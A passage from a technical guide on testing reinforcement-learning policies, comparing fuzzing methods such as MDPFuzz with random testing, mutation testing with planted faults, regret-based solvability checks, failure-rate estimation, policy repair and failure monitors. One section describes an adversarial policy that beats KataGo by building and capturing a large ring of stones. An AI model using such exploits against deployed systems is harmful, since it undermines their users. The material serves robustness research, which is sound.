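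The comparison also depends on when testing stops. Kang and colleagues plot the number of failures against time and measure the area under each curve, which is larger when a method finds its failures early. In BipedalWalker, the area is about 54,300 for the quality-diversity search and 48,400 for random testing. Since the search ended with fewer failures, it must have been ahead for part of the 12 hours and then fallen behind.

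CureFuzz started with 1,000 seeds and found exactly 1,000 BipedalWalker failures in each of the five repetitions. This suggests that the number of seeds limited the count, and a larger pool might have given a very different result. The count may therefore not measure CureFuzz's guidance at all.

The number of failures found also varies between experiments. When Kang and colleagues tested the BipedalWalker policy again before trying to repair it, random testing found 4,399 failures in 12 hours instead of 8,026. The reason is unclear. MDPFuzz found about twice as many failures as random testing in that experiment, so its lead is more consistent than either method's total.

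### More failures of fewer kinds

MDPFuzz does less well when judged by how many kinds of failure it finds. The next table gives the average number of clusters that Kang and colleagues found among the failing scenarios and among the sequences of states that followed. It omits Mountain Car because nearly every score there is 2.

| Method | BipedalWalker, scenarios | BipedalWalker, behaviour | CARLA, scenarios | CARLA, behaviour |
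|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Quality-diversity search | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

The number of clusters is chosen with the silhouette coefficient, which compares each failure's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The coefficient requires at least two clusters, so the lowest possible score is 2.0. MDPFuzz scored 2.0 for behaviour in every CARLA repetition, although it found nearly twice as many failures as random testing.

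Only the CARLA results support Kang and colleagues' description of SeqDivFuzz as especially good at finding diverse behaviour. In the other two tasks, it has the lowest possible behaviour score, and its strength is finding varied scenarios.

An engineer who wants to know how the CARLA policy can crash would therefore learn more from random testing's 157 failures than from MDPFuzz's 291. Kang and colleagues recommend combining tools, partly because different tools rarely found failures from the same initial seeds. In CARLA, a tester could divide the testing time between MDPFuzz and random scenarios, then group all the failures by behaviour.

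### Why the first-failure study disagrees

Kang and colleagues conclude that MDPFuzz is the best tool when time is limited. Lin and colleagues conclude that reward is a poor guide to finding failures in well-trained policies. In three of their four tasks, MDPFuzz needed more tests than random testing to find a first failure. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measured different things on different policies.

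The benchmark's policies fail so often that random testing would find a first failure after about 110 tests in Mountain Car, 55 in BipedalWalker and 15 in CARLA. At those rates, random pools the size of MDPFuzz's would contain about 90, 18 and 7 failures, respectively, before the first mutation. The benchmark therefore measures how quickly a search finds more failures when failures are already easy to find.

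The policies that Lin and colleagues test fail in 0.06% to 0.23% of random scenarios, and their experiment ends at the first failure. A search that is slow to reach a failing region but finds many failures once there would do badly in their study and well in the benchmark. MDPFuzz could well behave like this because, as suggested earlier for Cart Pole, it may keep returning to seeds that lie next to a failure.

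The choice of tasks also matters. Only Mountain Car appears in both studies with the same goal, and in both, MDPFuzz needed fewer tests there than random testing, not counting its preparation. The benchmark leaves out Cart Pole, where all passes earn the same return and MDPFuzz did worst in the first-failure study. It also leaves out Lunar Lander, where Lin et al. and Mazouni et al. both found that MDPFuzz performed about as well as random testing.

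For a policy that fails once in 50 scenarios, the benchmark is the better guide, and a mutation search is likely to find more failures than random testing in the same time. The first-failure results are more relevant if the policy fails only once in 2,000. Neither study covers how the methods compare after the first failure for a policy that fails so rarely. To find out, a tester would have to run both methods long enough to collect dozens of failures.

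### How much of the gain comes from the return

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the return. MDPFuzz uses the return to choose seeds by sensitivity and to keep mutants that have a lower return than their parents. Mazouni and colleagues removed the novelty test but kept both uses of the return. Kang and colleagues compared only complete tools. Random testing also lacks MDPFuzz's mutation step.

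Mutation could increase the number of failures even without guidance. If the program moves any mutant that leaves the permitted range back to the edge of that range, scenarios will collect at the edges after many mutations. Lin and colleagues expected the hardest starts to be there in three of their four tasks, so an unguided mutation search might find more failures than random testing just by testing the edges more often.

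A tester can separate these effects by running four versions of the search alongside random testing. The figures below are invented:

| How the search picks seeds | Which passing mutants it keeps | Failures per 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | A random share | 27 |
| By sensitivity | A random share | 31 |
| All equally likely | Those with a lower return | 28 |
| By sensitivity | Those with a lower return | 33 |

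If random testing finds 18 failures per 1,000 tests, the complete search finds 15 more. Mutation alone accounts for nine of the extra failures, and using the return accounts for the other six. Most of those six come from using the return to choose seeds, since keeping only lower-scoring mutants adds one or two. A comparison that keeps mutants at random should keep the same share as the return rule, so that both pools grow at the same rate.

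Another version would test whether the size of the return matters by ignoring the return and picking seeds whose perturbed copies failed. If this version did as well as MDPFuzz, the return would provide little information beyond which seeds are near a known failure, which the failure oracle already provides.

### Check the tests with planted faults

The result of comparing guided search with random testing on one policy depends on that policy's faults, which the tester doesn't know in advance. Mutation testing instead uses agents with planted faults. Tests that give the same results for faulty and sound agents would probably miss similar faults in a real policy.

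In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) based the planted faults on real mistakes by developers. They examined 2,787 items from GitHub and question-and-answer sites, sorted the mistakes into 48 types, and built eight of them into a tool. One ends training too early, and another changes the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards.

For each planted fault, they follow these steps:

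1. Train ten sound agents and ten faulty ones, in pairs that share the same random seed.
2. Run the tests on both agents in each pair and count the passes and failures.
3. Use Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely so large a difference would be if both agents had the same chance of failing. If the probability is below 5% and the faulty agent failed more often, the tests have detected the fault in that pair.
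4. Leave out the pairs in which the sound agent failed more often, and calculate the share of the others in which the tests detected the fault.

The mutation score is the average of these shares over all planted faults. Suppose each agent runs 50 tests and the sound one fails twice. If the faulty one fails nine times, the probability is 5.1% and the fault goes undetected. With ten failures, the probability is 2.8% and the tests detect the fault. If the sound agent never fails, the faulty one must fail at least six times for the tests to detect the fault. A fault that raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 1% would therefore almost never show up in 50 random tests, so the tester needs harder scenarios.

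Thomas and colleagues compared an easy set of tests with a hard one. For the easy set, they ran 200 random scenarios and kept the 50 in which the agent stayed furthest from failing. For the hard set, they trained a failure predictor and picked 100 scenarios, each the most likely to fail out of 500 random candidates. The table gives the mutation scores, with the training algorithm after each task:

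| Task | Easy tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, DQN | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Cart Pole, PPO | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Parking, SAC | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Parking, TQC | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Humanoid, TQC | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The hard tests detect more faults in every row, but the design exaggerates the difference. The hard set has twice as many tests, which makes any real difference easier to detect. With 100 tests per agent, the failure rates in the undetected example above would give 4 failures against 18, and a probability well below 1%. The easy set is also easier than a random one, so the table doesn't measure how much a predictor improves on random testing.

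Thomas and colleagues decide whether a fault is detected from the number of failures. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, which presents a tool called RLMutation, uses rewards instead. It compares three rules on the same agents, with 20 sound and 20 faulty ones for each fault. For Cart Pole agents trained with PPO, the verdicts on 12 planted faults differ widely:

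| Rule for detecting a fault | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| The faulty agent earns less than 90% of its sound partner's average reward in at least 80% of pairs | 6 of 12 |
| A statistical test finds a difference between the two groups' rewards | 8 of 12 |
| The faulty agents' rewards differ from the sound agents' by more than the sound agents' rewards differ among themselves | 10 of 12 |

A tester could therefore raise a mutation score just by changing the rule. Reward is also a poor measure of safety, since a fault that teaches a car to run stop signs may raise its reward. When return guides the search, a rule based on reward would also favour tests with low returns, whether or not the agent fails in them. Counting failures avoids both problems.

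The planted faults must be neither too easy nor too hard to detect. Thomas and colleagues ran their easy and hard tests on RLMutation's faults and detected at least 82% of them with either set, so they couldn't use those faults to tell which tests were better. In their own tool, they drop any fault that makes the agent fail in more than 90% of the training scenarios that the sound agent passes. They also drop faults that go undetected when the training scenarios are rerun.

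Thomas and colleagues did not test a search guided by return. To compare such a search with random testing, a tester could run each method separately on the sound and faulty agents of every pair, with the same budget. Fisher's test would no longer be suitable, because it assumes independent tests and mutants of the same seed resemble each other. Instead, the tester could count, for each method, the pairs in which it finds more failures in the faulty agent than in the sound one. If the fault made no difference, the count would reach nine or more out of ten pairs only about 1% of the time.

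Training takes the most time. Thomas and colleagues trained about 1,700 faulty agents, which would take ten weeks on one machine if each agent took an hour. That is too long for a team with a single policy to test, but it may be worthwhile for a team choosing a test method for many policies.

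## Judge whether a low-scoring scenario reveals a weakness

A policy can earn a low return because it acts badly or because little reward is available in the scenario. A car may arrive late because it took a wrong turn or because it met roadworks that no driver could have avoided. Even a failure may not reveal a weakness, since a robot may fall from a starting posture that no controller could have recovered from. Before engineers spend time on a scenario, the tester has to find out how much better the policy could have done there.

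### Regret: the gap to the best possible policy

Regret measures this gap. For a scenario x, it is

regret(x) = G*(x) − G(x)

Here G(x) is the return the tested policy earns from x, and G*(x) is the return the best possible policy would earn. Suppose a delivery robot loses one point per second, and the tester somehow knows the best possible return on two invented routes:

| Route | Tested policy | Best possible policy | Regret |
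|---|---|---|---|
| Long route through a crowded hall | −300 | −290 | 10 |
| Short route along an empty corridor | −120 | −60 | 60 |

A search for low returns would favour the crowded hall, although regret is lower there than in the corridor. In the hall, the robot is only 10 seconds slower than it could be. In the corridor, it takes twice as long as necessary, perhaps because it stops at every open door.

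Regret also filters out scenarios that no policy can handle. If every policy crashes immediately and earns −100, the regret is zero. But regret depends on the reward as much as the return does. In the stop-sign example, if the reward counts only arrival time, the best possible policy runs the sign, so a car that stops properly has positive regret.

A tester who cares about safety can instead check whether any policy could have avoided the failure. Pang and colleagues count a crash as a bug only if an optimal model, starting from the same state, could have completed the episode without crashing.

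Regret can rarely be computed, because it requires the best policy for each scenario. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, call the calculation intractable in all but the simplest tasks. A lower limit is easier to get. If another policy earns 110 in a scenario where the tested policy earns 90, the regret is at least 20.

### Run a second policy, or a person, on the same scenario

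Kang and colleagues checked solvability in their benchmark with a second policy. For each task, they chose the available policy that failed least often in random tests.

The check can also discard real failures. In CARLA, the tested policy fails in 7.2% of random scenarios and the second policy in 2.5%, so the check removes at most 35% of the failures that random testing finds. This limit doesn't apply to a guided search, because the search may move into a region where both policies fail.

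Checking failures against a second policy discards those that both policies share, and different policies can share many. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for 3D maze layouts that made an agent navigating from a first-person view fail. They found that the failures carried over to other agents, including some with very different architectures. Using one of those agents to check another would have discarded some of the most important findings.

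Moving such failures to a separate list is safer than deleting them. The tester can then try other reference policies on them, preferably ones trained differently, or search directly for a successful sequence of actions, as Tappler and colleagues did in Super Mario Bros.

A person can also serve as the reference. The agents that Ruderman and colleagues tested matched human players on average but never reached the goal in some surprisingly simple mazes. That average doesn't show that a person would have solved those mazes, so the tester has to let people play them. A path-finding program can confirm that a route to the goal exists, but it uses the full map, while the agent sees only what is in front of it. People who play with the same view, controls and time limit as the agent give a fairer comparison.

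Human play is slow, though. At five minutes per maze, playing through 300 failures would take 25 hours. Human play also helps little in tasks that people do badly, such as controlling every joint of a humanoid.

### Give the policy an easier version of the same task

Comparing a policy's results on two related scenarios can sometimes show that a failure was avoidable. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues build on π-fuzz, a 2022 testing framework that runs the policy on pairs of scenarios. One scenario in each pair is a relaxation of the other, meaning that any solution to the harder one also solves the easier one. If the policy passes the harder scenario but fails the easier one, the failure was avoidable, because the policy's solution to the harder scenario would have worked.

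Suppose a game level has two pits, and the tester fills in the first. The jumps that cleared both pits would still get the policy to the end of the level. If the policy passes the original level but falls into the remaining pit in the easier one, it could have succeeded by repeating its earlier actions. The tester doesn't need another policy or a person to show this.

The tester learns nothing from this method if the policy fails both scenarios. The result can also be misleading if the second scenario is not easier. For example, removing a car from a junction may make the scenario harder because a lorry that was waiting behind the car can now arrive sooner. If the simulator's randomness is fixed, the tester can check by replaying the actions from the harder scenario in the easier one. If the replay passes, the easier scenario is solvable.

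Eniser and colleagues extend the idea from failures to returns. In their version of action-policy testing, a state is a bug if the policy's expected return from it could be higher. They run the policy N times from each of two states, one easier than the other, and report a bug if the easier state gives the lower return in all N comparisons.

The choice of N matters because returns vary by chance. If returns from both states follow the same distribution and never tie, the easier state loses all N comparisons with probability 1/2ᴺ. In a pool of 1,000 such pairs, N = 5 would give about 31 false reports and N = 10 about one.

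This definition covers far more than failures. If a car arrives a second later than it could have, that is a bug, so an imperfect policy may have bugs almost everywhere. A tester can rank the bugs by the average difference in return, but still needs the failure oracle to pick out the dangerous ones.

### What training methods reveal about regret

Some training methods choose scenarios, which the training literature calls levels, to suit the policy's current abilities. These methods also have to distinguish a weak policy from an impossible scenario, because a policy learns nothing from a task it can't solve.

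*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) compares training agents on levels chosen for low reward with training them on levels chosen for high estimated regret, a method called PAIRED. In two kinds of maze they had never seen, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials, compared with 10% and 0% for agents trained on the lowest-reward levels. Rutherford and colleagues note that choosing levels for low reward often produces unsolvable ones. A tester who searches for low returns without checking solvability may also end up with unsolvable scenarios.

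A later method, ACCEL, mutates the levels with the highest estimated regret, much as MDPFuzz mutates promising seeds. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), ACCEL agents solved a large maze in 53% of trials. The next best method, which replays high-scoring levels without mutating them, solved it in 25%.

Both methods only estimate regret, and Rutherford and colleagues found that common estimates are poor. One estimate, MaxMC, takes the highest return the agent has ever earned on a level and subtracts the return that the agent's own network predicts, so an error in the prediction makes the score wrong too.

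A test on 2,500 levels of JaxNav, in which a robot navigates by laser distance readings, compared each estimate with the level's learnability. Learnability is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds. It is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. MaxMC, one of the estimates, did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate, so agents trained with it spent much of their time on levels they had already mastered.

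Rutherford and colleagues then trained agents directly on the levels with the highest learnability. By default, their method tries 5,000 random levels and keeps the top 1,000. In four sets of tasks, it outperformed the regret-based methods they tried, especially on each agent's worst levels.

The problem was the estimates of regret, not regret itself. In single-robot JaxNav, success is all or nothing, so the regret on a solvable level is close to 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate. An agent trained on solvable levels chosen by this score did about as well as one trained on levels chosen by learnability. When Rutherford and colleagues also allowed unsolvable levels, the score worked badly, because p is zero on every unsolvable level and those levels therefore get the highest possible score.

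*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) later applied regret to a different weakness, in which a policy competently pursues the wrong goal because both goals led to similar behaviour in training. Suppose the exit was always in the top right corner of the training mazes, and the policy learned to head for that corner. If the exit moves, the policy will have high regret because it could easily have walked to the exit instead.

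Learnability is useful for choosing what to train on but is a poor score for finding failures. A tester wants to find solvable scenarios in which the policy always fails, but these have a learnability of zero, the same as impossible ones. If both the policy and the simulator are deterministic, the success rate p is always 0 or 1, so learnability is zero for every scenario.

### Estimate the failure rate separately

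Even if every failure reveals a real weakness, the share of tests that fail in a guided search does not measure the policy's overall failure rate. In CARLA, for example, the same policy failed more than twice as often under MDPFuzz as under random testing.

If the tester knows how likely the method was to choose each scenario, importance weights can correct for the uneven sampling:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

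Here n is the number of tests and F(xᵢ) is 1 if test i fails. P(xᵢ) is the probability of the scenario under the stated distribution, and Q(xᵢ) is the probability that the test method chooses it. The correction by Uesato and colleagues, described earlier, is a special case.

Suppose it rains in 10% of real journeys, but the tester makes half of 1,000 test journeys rainy. The policy fails in 30 of the 500 rainy tests and 2 of the 500 dry ones, or 3.2% overall. Each rainy failure gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each dry one a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The estimated failure rate for real journeys is (30 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.8) / 1,000 = 0.96%, less than a third of the rate in the tests.

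This correction is much harder with a mutation search because Q changes whenever a mutant joins the pool and whenever the validity check rejects one. More fundamentally, Q must be above zero wherever the policy can fail. If small mutations never take the search to a failing region far from its seeds, weighting cannot account for the failures there. It is usually simpler to estimate the failure rate with a separate set of random tests and use the guided search only to find examples of failures.

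If n random tests all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. This follows from the earlier rule of 3/p runs. For 1,000 passes, the limit is 0.3%.

The same limit applies to the second policy that Kang and colleagues use for BipedalWalker. It failed in none of 1,000 random scenarios, but its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, almost a fifth of the tested policy's 1.6%. The solvability check could therefore discard a noticeable share of real failures, even with a reference policy that never failed in testing.

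The 3/n limit requires independent random draws from the stated distribution. A thousand passing mutants don't meet this requirement, because they may all come from the same safe region, and a thousand scenarios that engineers have already used to improve the policy don't meet it either.

For very rare failures, n becomes impractically large. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center, poses the same problem for language models. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has some property, such as leading to a catastrophe, when ordinary sampling would probably never produce an example.

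Selecting the worst scenarios creates another bias if the policy or simulator involves chance. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time in every one of 10,000 scenarios, and the tester runs each scenario ten times. In the worst 1% of scenarios, the policy will succeed six times or fewer, although those scenarios are no harder than the rest. Rutherford and colleagues avoid this bias by running the policy again on the levels that looked worst and reporting only the new results.

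### Strong average play with exploitable failures

The Go program KataGo plays far better than the best human players and rarely makes ordinary mistakes, but it has a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level.

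The opponent beats KataGo by leading it to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. Human amateurs act as a reference policy because they can beat this opponent. Their wins show that the task is possible, so KataGo's losses must come from its own play.

Games against normal opponents showed little of this weakness because normal opponents don't play that way. The attack also allows more freedom than the searches described so far, since the attacking opponent chooses moves throughout the game. A tester who could change only the opening position would have had more trouble finding the weakness.

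Repairing the weakness proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents, most of which used other versions of the ring attack. A tester should run a new search on a repaired policy, because replaying old failures can make the repair look better than it is.

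### Whether the failures help to repair the policy

Pang and colleagues report that repairing their models with the failures MDPFuzz found eliminated 79% of crashes without reducing accuracy. Kang and colleagues later tried repairing models with the failures from all six methods in their benchmark and got much less consistent results.

They used only BipedalWalker, because Mountain Car was too simple and training in CARLA would have taken more than a month. For each method, they gathered 10,000 steps from failed episodes and mixed them with 90,000 steps from the policy's original training data. Each step from a failure was ten times as likely to be drawn as a normal step, so failures made up about 53% of what the policy trained on. They then ran every method on every repaired policy for 12 hours.

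The table gives the change in the number of failures found by the method that supplied the training failures, then the change in the number found by random testing. The last column gives the failure rate in the 1,000 random scenarios that Kang and colleagues set aside. This rate was 1.6% before the repair.

| Source of training failures | Failures found by the same method | Failures found by random testing | Failure rate after repair |
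|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −8.1% | 2.6% |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −10.7% | 1.3% |
| CureFuzz | 0.0% | +47.8% | 1.7% |
| G-Model | −14.1% | +27.6% | 1.3% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | 1.6% |
| Quality-diversity search | −41.5% | +15.1% | 1.9% |

The quality-diversity method produced the best repair as measured by its own search. But random testing found 15% more failures in the repaired policy than before the repair, and MDPFuzz found 31% more. The repair seems to have removed the kind of failure that the quality-diversity search finds while adding others. CureFuzz's result of 0% is hard to interpret because its supply of seeds may have limited the number of failures it found, as in the main comparison.

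SeqDivFuzz found just 85 failures, but they were the only ones that reduced the count for all six methods, by between 2.0% and 79.5%. The number of failures therefore doesn't determine how useful they are for repair. Kang and colleagues suggest that removing near-duplicate episodes before training helps.

The last two columns sometimes show opposite results. After repair using the failures found by random testing, a 12-hour random test found fewer failures, but the failure rate in the 1,000 reserved scenarios rose from 1.6% to 2.6%. The 12-hour figure is more precise because it is based on thousands of failures, while the reserved scenarios produced only 16 failures before repair and 26 after.

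Kang and colleagues also report how many of the 1,000 scenarios the policy passed before each repair but failed afterwards, so we can work out how many old failures each repair fixed. After repair with MDPFuzz's failures, the policy failed 13 scenarios, 9 of them new, so the repair had fixed 12 of the original 16 failures. Repair with random testing's failures fixed 10 and introduced 20. Even the difference between 10 and 20 could be due to chance. If a change were equally likely in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur about 10% of the time.

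None of these results separates the effect of the failures from the effect of further training. A tester could separate them by fine-tuning another copy of the policy on normal steps alone. The tester also needs more than 1,000 random scenarios. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1.6% to 1.3% requires about 25,000 independent tests of each version of the policy. In BipedalWalker, where random testing runs about ten episodes a second, that takes roughly 40 minutes per version.

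Eniser and colleagues use the bugs during training instead of afterwards. They test the policy after every 2% of training and use the bugs they find as extra starting states. They adjust how often training starts from a bug, because doing so too often could make the policy worse from ordinary starting states. Across six tasks, they report that the number of bugs fell clearly in two (Lunar Lander and a highway simulation) and slightly in two others, with mixed results in the remaining two. Training with bugs also produced high-reward policies somewhat less often.

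The bug counts may overstate how well the method works, because the tests during training and the extra starting states come from the same fixed pool of state pairs. Fewer bugs in that pool could mean that the policy has learned those particular states, so a fresh pool would be a better test.

### Whether the failures help to predict new ones

Testers can also use failures to train a monitor, a model that predicts during an episode when the policy is about to fail. Pang and colleagues trained one on the activity inside the policy's network, which was different in episodes that ended in a crash. Its area under the ROC curve was above 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The monitor needs access to the network, but the search that found the crashes doesn't.

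Kang and colleagues trained monitors that use only observations and actions. They took the last 25 steps before the fall from each failed BipedalWalker episode, and 25 consecutive steps from a random point in each successful one. They trained a separate monitor on each method's failures and tested every monitor on the failures from all six methods. Accuracy ranged from 93.17% to 100%, and at most 5.16% of the successful episodes caused a false alarm.

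These figures come from balanced data, in which 30% of the samples are failures, so a monitor that never gave a warning would be 70% accurate. The monitor trained on failures from random testing and tested on those from CureFuzz had the lowest accuracy, 93.17%. It raised a false alarm in only 0.24% of successful episodes, so nearly all its errors must be missed failures. If 30% of the test samples were failures, it missed about 22% of them.

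False alarms also matter more when failures are rare. In 10,000 ordinary episodes, the BipedalWalker policy would fail about 160 times. At its highest false-alarm rate, 5.16%, the monitor would give about 500 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its warnings would precede a fall.

A monitor in use would also check each episode many times. An episode of 300 steps contains 12 separate windows of 25 steps. If the errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.24% per window would still trigger at least one warning in about 2.8% of successful episodes. That makes about 280 false warnings in 10,000 episodes, more than the number of falls.

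The experiment doesn't measure how early the warning comes. During the last 25 steps, the robot may already be toppling, which is easy to recognise but may be too late to correct. A tester could train and test the monitor on windows that end 25, 50 or 100 steps before the fall, then check whether a backup controller can still prevent the fall from each point.
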